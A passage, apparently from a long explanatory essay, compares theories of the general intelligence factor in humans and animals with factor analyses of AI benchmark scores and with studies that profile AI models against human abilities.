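Tredoux is right about the arithmetic. In the example above, each test correlates at about 0.71 with a person's total number of strong elements, and that total could fairly be called general ability. But the total is only a count of separate elements. Strengthening one element would raise scores only on the tests that use it, whereas strengthening a single common cause would raise scores on every test. We can't tell from correlations which account is true. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of both and finds them statistically indistinguishable,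 although they imply very different things about the brain.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that if tests draw on shared elements, brain damage should weaken many abilities at once, yet it sometimes destroys one and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid the evidence behind such criticisms is. A mind with many shared parts and a few specialized ones could produce both the correlations between test scores and the isolated losses.

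In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more definite account of what the tests share, called process overlap theory. According to the theory, many tests require processes of attention and control, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Each test also requires more specific processes, such as those for handling words or shapes. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but not for a lapse of attention.

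Suppose someone meets a puzzle's demands on attention 60 percent of the time and its spatial demands 90 percent of the time. If the two are independent, that person solves the puzzle 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9), and perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 60 percent. Attention also limits their scores on verbal and numerical puzzles, so scores on all these puzzles correlate across many people.

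Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent mental processes. A standard statistical model with g at the top fitted the scores well, even though the simulation contained no general ability. This shows only that overlapping processes could produce such scores, because the researchers chose the overlaps themselves. Data from real people fitted the theory less well. It predicts that several attention processes contribute separately to g, but in three earlier studies only one measure did. Conway and colleagues mainly blame the methods of those studies. They may be right, but the prediction is still unconfirmed.

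Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how children develop. A larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that help one another grow:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, xⱼ, helps xᵢ, and the sum (Σ) covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fraction of every other ability.

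With M equal to 0.25 in both directions, a child whose limits are 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning ends up at about 12.3 for vocabulary and 9.1 for reasoning. If the two limits vary equally across children and are uncorrelated, the final abilities still correlate at 0.47.

Gilles Gignac, a critic of mutualism, argues that g is stable from the age of three, whereas the correlations should grow throughout childhood if abilities strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. The model does fit the finding that progress in one skill usually does little for distant ones, because it needs only weak links between abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a common cause, shared processes and mutual strengthening may all contribute.

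### General factors in animals

The best evidence for general factors in animals comes from mice. In a typical set of tests, a mouse finds its way through mazes, tells odors apart and learns to avoid something unpleasant. Burkart and colleagues report that a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in scores. In one study of 43 mice, the factor didn't simply reflect fear or physical fitness. Training the animals' working memory also raised their general scores, mainly by improving their attention, as process overlap theory would predict.

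The small number of tests inflates these percentages, which makes them look similar to the human ones. By the formula given earlier, a factor accounts for 35 percent of the variation in six tests when the average correlation between the tests is only 0.22. With ten tests, the average correlation must be 0.33 to 0.56 to reach the human range of 40 to 60 percent.

Results for great apes are mixed. One team tested 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, with genes accounting for about half of the differences between individuals. Another team, using a similar set of tests on 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, found no general factor in either species. Many other studies have found a general factor in people, so the negative result for chimpanzees may be due to the tests or the analysis.

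Studies of birds and dogs have also found general factors, but often in very small samples, such as 16 New Zealand robins. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, warns that several tests may all depend on one simple mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) go further and reject any inference from a general factor to how animals think. They consider general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a trait that animals have. Thomson's model supports their caution because it produces a general factor from independent parts.

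Comparisons between species bear more directly on Kelly's remark that no zoologist can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Zoologists can come close to doing this for primates. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task, in which a single factor correctly predicted 85 percent of the rankings. Great apes ranked above all the others. This is good evidence for a rough scale among related animals whose similar hands and eyes let them attempt the same tasks, but it can't be used to rank an octopus.

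Even related species can have quite different profiles. The 106 chimpanzees did as well as the two-year-olds on physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden objects and comparing quantities, but the children did better on social tasks, such as understanding what another person intends. Evolution can also strengthen one ability without improving the rest. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places, but Burkart and colleagues note that such specialized abilities typically don't help with problems they didn't evolve to solve.

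### Ayumu's number memory

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu is probably the most famous example of an animal outperforming people on a memory test. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported in 2007, numerals appeared on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they replaced. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right roughly 80 percent of the time and university students roughly 40 percent.

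However, Ayumu had practiced extensively with numerals on a screen, and the students had not. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practiced the task matched his accuracy. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students clearly beat him. These samples are tiny, but two people are enough to refute the claim that no human can do what Ayumu did.

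Ayumu's result is still striking, because a chimpanzee that can't hold a conversation did as well as two trained adults on a hard memory task. It also shows how much a human baseline depends on practice, since Ayumu did far better than people who had not trained, but only as well as some who had and clearly worse than others.

### From one species to another kind of mind

Correlations between test scores within a species don't measure what that species is good or bad at. If everyone lost 30 points on every vocabulary test, the correlations between human test scores would stay the same, because they depend only on how people differ from the human average. Human test scores can therefore have a strong general factor even if humans are excellent at language and poor at following a scent.

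A general factor (g) also does not measure how versatile any one mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes this point by calling g a feature of a population sample. A thousand identical copies of a mind that excelled at everything would have no general factor, because there would be no differences between them to correlate.

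The possible causes of g are another reason not to assume that AI will follow the human pattern. People need working memory both to follow a long argument and to do sums in their head, so the two skills tend to go together. An AI system might do the sums with a calculator and follow the argument in some other way, so improving one skill might not improve the other.

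## What benchmark scores of AI models show

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists look for one in people, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate across models. If models that are good at programming also tend to do well on medical questions, scores on those two benchmarks correlate positively.

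People design benchmarks differently from human tests. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025), designers of human tests define the ability they want to measure and then try to rule out other explanations for a high score. Benchmark designers tend to gather as many questions as they can and treat them as a sample of the ability, which is possible because models don't get tired. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions. A test that long gives a very precise score, but the score can still measure something other than the intended ability.

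AI models are also less independent of one another than the people psychologists can test. Companies build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as its rivals, and know in advance which benchmarks customers will look at. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute warns that these conditions could make scores correlate even if the models have no single ability in common.

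### How much one number captures

The first researchers to analyze the scores found different numbers of factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported in 2023 that three factors best described the scores of 29 language models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence because the scores seemed to reflect stored knowledge more than skill with unfamiliar problems.

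Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79 when they were in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they were in different categories. The second figure should be much lower than the first if these models' abilities in mathematics and coding varied separately.

If ten tests all correlated at 0.68, their first principal component would account for (1 + 9 × 0.68) / 10, or 71 percent, of the variation, by the formula given earlier for people and mice. In people the share is 40 to 60 percent.

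Direct measurements are close to this estimate. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (April 2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions across 163 tasks and found a factor that accounted for almost 70 percent.

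Krumdick and colleagues also used the correlations to predict how new models would score. From a model's answers to only 16 questions, their best method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This would be impossible if every task needed its own separate ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest figure, with the first component capturing about half of the variation. The analysis leaves out benchmarks created before 2023 and includes some unusual ones, such as running a factory in a computer game. With dozens of benchmarks, the first component's share is close to the average correlation between them, so a share of one half implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5. The benchmarks that count most in the component still all have positive weights, and they range from graduate-level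 science questions to repairing software.

### How many factors to keep

Any table of scores yields a largest factor, a second-largest and so on, even if the scores are random. To decide which factors to take seriously, researchers often shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any real correlations between columns, and measure the factors in the shuffled table. They keep only the factors from the original table that are larger than these. Using this check, Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor, Krumdick and colleagues found up to three, and Epoch AI found one large component and a borderline second.

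A more generous rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single test does. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, combined this rule with a requirement that the factors together cover 85 percent of the variation. They got eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, though they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. The factors have names such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

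The generous rule can keep factors that arise by chance. In one of Krakauer's analyses, of nine models on six benchmarks, the second factor explained about as much variation as one and a half tests, so the rule would have kept it. But in one out of twenty tables of shuffled scores, the second factor explained more variation than 1.9 tests.

The eight factors can still be useful even if most of the variation lies along one dimension. Maimon and colleagues compare two models with almost identical ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The models had clearly different strengths across the eight factors, which would matter to someone who needs a model to summarize long contracts.

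### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can track progress over many years. A single benchmark cannot, because very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100 percent.

To fit the index, Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

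expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27 percent, one at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 73 percent. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the statistical program can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

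Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which would give it the kind of unit that footballing ability lacks. But this depends on the S-shaped curve being right, because a different curve could keep the models in the same order and change the distances between them.

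Benchmark scores predicted from the index mostly match the real ones, which is evidence that models have one general ability. The index alone is not evidence of this, because Epoch AI assumes a single dimension in order to calculate it. Epoch AI calls the assumption over-simplified, and a highly specialized model can get a low score while being excellent in its own field. Partly for this reason, there are separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model could score 160 on the mathematics version and 155 overall.

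### Mixing old weak models with new strong ones

High correlations can appear even when abilities are unrelated among models of the same age. Suppose a researcher gives a law test and a mathematics test to equal numbers of old and new models. The old models average 30 on both tests and the new ones average 70. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and a model's law score does not help predict its mathematics score.

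The two generations average 30 and 70, each 20 points from the overall average of 50. This difference adds 20², or 400, to the variance of each test and moves both scores in the same direction. The differences within each generation add only 5², or 25, and are unrelated between the two tests. The correlation is therefore 400/425, or 0.94. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 95 percent of the variation overall, but only about 10 percent within either generation. A gap of just under 15 points between the generations would produce Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68.

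Epoch AI acknowledges that the range of models a benchmark covers can affect how closely its results match those of other benchmarks. One benchmark in its comparison, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

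Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, though all ten correlations stayed positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. This suggests that release date explains some of the general factor, but not all of it. However, the sample is small, and subtracting a straight line can't fully remove a sudden jump between generations of models.

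Size can have the same effect as age, because larger models tend to do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of 4,395 publicly downloadable models on 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that the model's size predicted. By the formula above, that would cut the first component's share from about 66 percent to 51 percent.

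Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the AI models' size. In the thesis's simplest statistical model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tasks had in common. In the preferred one, which includes size, the largest factor accounted for only 41 percent. But size can't be the main reason the dominant factor split up. The preferred statistical model also corrects for lucky guesses and for scores bunching up near the top of the scale, and the factor split in almost the same way when Kearns made that correction without including size.

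Whether researchers should subtract the effect of size depends on what they want to know. If making a model larger improves everything at once, then size is one of the causes of general ability, and subtracting its effect removes part of what the researchers were trying to measure. The uncorrected correlation is the useful one for predicting an unknown model's coding score from its law score, while the corrected one is better for finding out whether models of the same size and age also differ in some general ability.

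In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard that Kearns used. They warn that many are slightly altered copies of a few originals, so the sample provides less evidence than the same number of independent models would. After allowing for this, they still found a general factor that rises reliably with model size, along with a separate part for each of the six benchmarks.

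The leaderboard separates strong models from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which model is best. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for who submitted them and how they were tuned. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, although about 90 percent of that group stayed in the top 10 percent. The highest places therefore depend heavily on who submitted a model and how it was tuned, and not only on its general ability.

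### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. He analyzed the models of each period separately, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs. His last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

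| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall from 92 percent to companies developing their models in different ways. In the second period, they all relied on larger models and more data, and models improved at everything together. Later, some companies concentrated on code or long chains of reasoning, and others changed the internal design of their models.

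Reasoning models can't explain the whole fall, because the share had already dropped to 80 percent before they came out. The last figure is also too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Krakauer's shuffling check shows that with seven models and four benchmarks, chance alone produces a first component of 64 percent or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance produces a share that large much more often, and he says he can't apply the check to that period.

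Another reason for caution, even with a large sample, is that correlations between tests depend on how much the models differ in general ability. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part and an unrelated part specific to that test. If the general part has a standard deviation of 10 among the models and the specific part has one of 5, any two tests correlate at 100/125, or 0.8. If a later group of models is more closely matched, and the general part has a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation falls to 25/50, or 0.5. With four tests, the first component's share of the variance drops from 85 to 63 percent, although general ability contributes to each score in the same way as before.

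Something like this may have happened in 2024 and 2025, as several companies' best models approached full marks on the older benchmarks. When nearly every model scores above 90 percent, the remaining differences come largely from odd questions and errors in the answer key. Krakauer calls such a benchmark useless for this kind of analysis. His figures are compatible with a weakening general factor, but they would look much the same if the leading models had become harder to tell apart.

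He also argues that models now gain some abilities at the expense of others. When he removed the general component from the scores on five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing it produces negative correlations by itself. Because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general component, each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, so a high leftover score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others. If the leftover scores vary equally on all five, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off. The two clearly positive correlations that remained are more informative. One was between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other was between school arithmetic and short programming tasks. They may reflect narrower abilities beneath the general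 factor.

### Deep and contingent generality

Suppose the general factor is as strong as most of these studies suggest. Epoch AI describes two very different worlds that could produce it.

In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs a model's performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for all the work. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world, since they learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialized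 programs at many language tasks.

This is the statistical version of Spearman and Thomson's dispute about human intelligence. It matters more for AI because developers choose what to train. If the link between abilities is deep, a company that trained a model to excel at chemistry would also get one that is good at law, but if the link is contingent, the company could train the chemistry ability without the legal one.

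Epoch AI's borderline second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it tend to be good at office tasks and operating a computer, while those that score low tend to be good at understanding video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the nickname "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that carry out long programming tasks, and Epoch AI suggests that this didn't make them exceptional at advanced mathematics, though it admits that the evidence is weak. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if every improvement spread to all abilities, although the benefits of such training might also spread widely.

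Deliberately specialized models provide better evidence. Krumdick and colleagues found Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model built for mathematics, the hardest to predict. Their predictions for it became much more accurate when they allowed for several abilities instead of one. Hardy and colleagues found that the part of the score specific to following instructions didn't increase with model size, but was much higher in models with a certain kind of extra training. The same models tended to do worse on the part specific to solving long story puzzles, though that finding was less reliable. Developers can therefore change some abilities without a matching change in the rest, as the causal claim about separate abilities requires.

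Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart by testing models on an unusual task that wasn't in their training data. Scores on that task should follow the general factor in a deep world but needn't in a contingent one. However, outsiders rarely know what the training data contains. New benchmarks also get more attention if the top models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

Haznitrama and colleagues come close to running this test. They gave ten models three kinds of task adapted from psychologists' tests of people, and the overall results correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. However, scores on picture puzzles, in which the model must find the missing shape in a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. These puzzles seem to test a separate ability, but ten models are too few to be sure. The true correlation could plausibly be as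 high as 0.68, which is Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories.

An experiment would be more decisive than any table of scores from finished models. A developer could take two copies of one model, give one extra training in chemistry alone, and then test both on other subjects such as law, programming and visual puzzles. Improvement in every subject would support the deep reading, while improvement only in chemistry would support the contingent one. The result might well lie between the two, with gains in physics but none in law, and it might depend on the kind of training.

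Progress need not slow down in either world. In the contingent one, Epoch AI expects all scores to keep rising as long as companies can pay for training data and computing power in every field. But companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, and an ability that nobody paid for could stay weak.

### A general factor doesn't make a profile even

These studies all compare models with one another, not with people. As with human test scores, the correlations don't measure what the whole group is good or bad at. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a law exam and 10, 20 and 30 on a set of visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, but if people average 70 on the exam and 80 on the puzzles, the best model is 20 points above the human average on the exam and 50 points below it on the puzzles.

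Abilities do go together across AI models, and on these benchmarks more strongly than mental test scores do across people, although Karpathy and The Yale Review's essay both claim that abilities go together in people but not in AI. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics will probably beat most of them at coding too, but a model that beats people at mathematics won't necessarily beat them at coding, or at counting the pages of a document. The general factor measures how far a model has advanced in the way AI models tend to, and models that advance this way may pass the human level early in some abilities and late in others.

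## Humans and AI models measured on the same tests

To find out where people lead and where AI models do, researchers have to give both the same tests. They also need a common unit, so that they can compare a lead on one test with a shortfall on another. Morris and colleagues use the human standard deviation, by which Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. They combine such distances into a single number, the jaggedness index:

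1. For each task, take the model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations.
2. Clip the result. With a limit of 3, for example, a distance of 8 becomes 3 and a distance of −5 becomes −3. This stops one extreme score from swamping the rest.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped distances.

In symbols, J = √(Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N), where zᵢ is the clipped distance on one task, z̄ is the average distance and N is the number of tasks.

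Gemini 2.5 Pro's two distances average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's distances are 2.29 and 0.47, which average 1.38 and give an index of 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less uneven because it improved more on the puzzles. A model equally far below people at everything, or equally far above them, would have an index of zero.

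If people's scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4, the average person would score about 0.44 on the same unevenness index. About one person in 170 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in ten would be as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro.

Apart from there being only two tests, their maximum scores also affect the result. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so full marks would put a model 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, compared with only 1.57 for full marks on the puzzles. A model that got everything right would therefore have an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the top in mathematics, which left its successor more room to improve on the puzzles.

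Clipping can hide unevenness. A model 4 standard deviations ahead of people on one task and 30 ahead on another would get a 3 for both, so its index would be zero. As models pull further ahead of people, they could look less uneven by this measure even if the gaps between their abilities grew.

The indexes also depend on which people the models are compared with. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults instead of competition entrants, and those adults averaged 1 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would reach the limit of 3, and their indexes would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3.

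### People and models on four scales

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a comparison that covers far more benchmarks. Its researchers tried to place groups of people on the same scale as models by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index. But most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can fit both patterns, so the researchers had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy out of their single index.

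They then gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score again follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(Σ aₖθₖ − D)))

Here θₖ is the test-taker's level on one ability, aₖ is how much that ability counts for the benchmark, D is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from guessing. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities sum to D should score 62.5 percent. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

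The statistical program finds the four abilities itself, and the researchers named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average humans, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, very hard mathematics | Above all nine human groups | Already ahead |
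| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | Quizzes on which models from 2024 already did well | Unknown, since none of the best models took them | None |

The best models lead human experts by a large margin on science tests. On a chemistry test, domain experts score 43 percent and the best model 81 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, experts score 81 percent and the best model 95 percent, while skilled generalists score 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. But the researchers warn against concluding that models are better scientists. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this scale, including models that nobody would trust to run an experiment. The benchmarks mainly test recall across a whole field,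 so a chemist who knows one branch deeply will miss many questions about the others.

The forecasts extend recent trends in a straight line, and their 95 percent ranges span years. They are based on a table of test-takers and benchmarks that is only 6 percent filled, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities. To get a stable answer, the researchers assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, so the results can't reveal an ability in which experts are worse. They also expected each new model in a series to improve on the last, unless its scores strongly suggested otherwise.

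Four of the ten final runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best models are still below average humans on abstract puzzles but will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well. Better human baselines would help most in choosing between them, because the human positions on the agentic scale come from only a handful of measurements.

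The main pattern is more certain than the dates. In all ten runs, the best models ranked above every human group in science and below experts on abstract puzzles. The four-ability version was also much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. If the trends continue, though, by about 2028 models will be ahead of people on all three scales that have forecasts.

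### Ten human abilities

Such an analysis can include only abilities that existing benchmarks test. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a list of human abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy and then looking for tasks that test each one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers it a strength that the list is fixed in advance, because a company can't then quietly drop the abilities on which its model does badly.

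| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out hidden rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts |
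| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Rotating and folding shapes in the mind |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reacting and comparing |

In the memory tests, a system has to recall things like the name of someone it met, or the ending of a draft novel it read, the day before. GPT-5 scored zero on all of them. In the speed tests, it got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but zero for the other seven tasks, such as moving a pointer or reacting to a signal.

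The scale can show where a model falls short of people but not how far ahead it is. The maximum for mathematics is ten points, so GPT-5 would score the same whether it was as good as a proficient adult or far better. A score of 100 requires mastery of all ten abilities, which many college graduates lack. Graders judge each task by hand using written descriptions and examples, so two graders can reach different totals.

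AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, based on its total score. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a total can mislead, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's prompt so that it doesn't need to remember the code. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI leaves unclear whether performance with the help of a prompt is enough. If a chatbot recalls yesterday's shopping list because its software saved the list and pasted it into today's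 prompt, a grader could reasonably give it credit for memory or not.

Some of these weaknesses have shrunk in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 percent of the visual puzzles that Morris and colleagues used, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 75 percent, compared with a human average of 64 percent. The Policy Lab's results suggest a similar change on abstract puzzles, at least in six runs out of ten, and companies have released stronger models since then. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its long-term memory scores are a poor guide to what the best models can remember now.

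### Rating what each question demands

A model's percentage on a benchmark depends on which questions the designers chose. To avoid this problem, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the questions before they score the models. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above.

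GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on how much each one requires of different abilities. For example, in a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

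To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, then find the level of demand at which the model would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 4.3. It correctly answered 62 percent of the questions used for that estimate. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would fall below 40, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

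The 15 models had quite different strengths and weaknesses. Larger models knew more, while reasoning models did better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. The result about other minds comes from only about 300 questions. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), from Cambridge Judge Business School, reports that the paper was published in *Nature* and adds that the scales help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Some tests need only simple reasoning and others need a great deal, so a model can pass the first kind and fail the second.

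The ratings also show that many benchmarks test something other than what their names suggest. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were designed to measure with the abilities their questions did measure. The best match was 40 percent, and nine benchmarks had no match. For example, a civil service exam intended to test logic also required a lot of knowledge. A model that outscores people on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore have done so because it knows more.

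Zhou and colleagues didn't profile any people, so ADeLe can't yet show where models outperform them. A future study could use its scales to profile both people and models.

### Capability profiles for work

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted this method to assess which jobs suit which AI systems. They started with 18 abilities that most adults share. They dropped two because the AI models that rated the questions gave conflicting ratings for them, and merged the rest into eight groups because hard questions tend to need several abilities. They estimated the ability profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI.

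All six profiles had a similar shape. The strongest abilities were factual memory, language and social understanding, and the weakest were planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (keeping track of objects that are out of sight). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning on the researchers' scale, far above the next best score of 2.37, but it was still weak at object permanence.

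The shape of these profiles is less certain than it looks. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another, and they haven't yet checked the levels against people's scores, so a 6 for factual memory may not be better than a 2 for planning. The systems correctly answered 59 percent of the questions that needed factual memory and 57 percent of those that needed reasoning about how to use things, so the large gap between those two abilities comes mostly from how the statistical model divides the credit for each answer. The three weakest abilities are also the hardest to separate from the others in that model.

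For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees chose the abilities that mattered most for their work. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures ranked near the top for almost every activity, from checking products to managing people. As a result, the ranking of systems hardly changed from one activity to another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. An uneven system can therefore be the best available choice for every activity, provided that its rivals are uneven in the same way. The scores only compare systems with one another and don't predict how often any of them will succeed, so even the top-ranked system may be unable to do the work.

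### Whether human tests measure the same thing in a model

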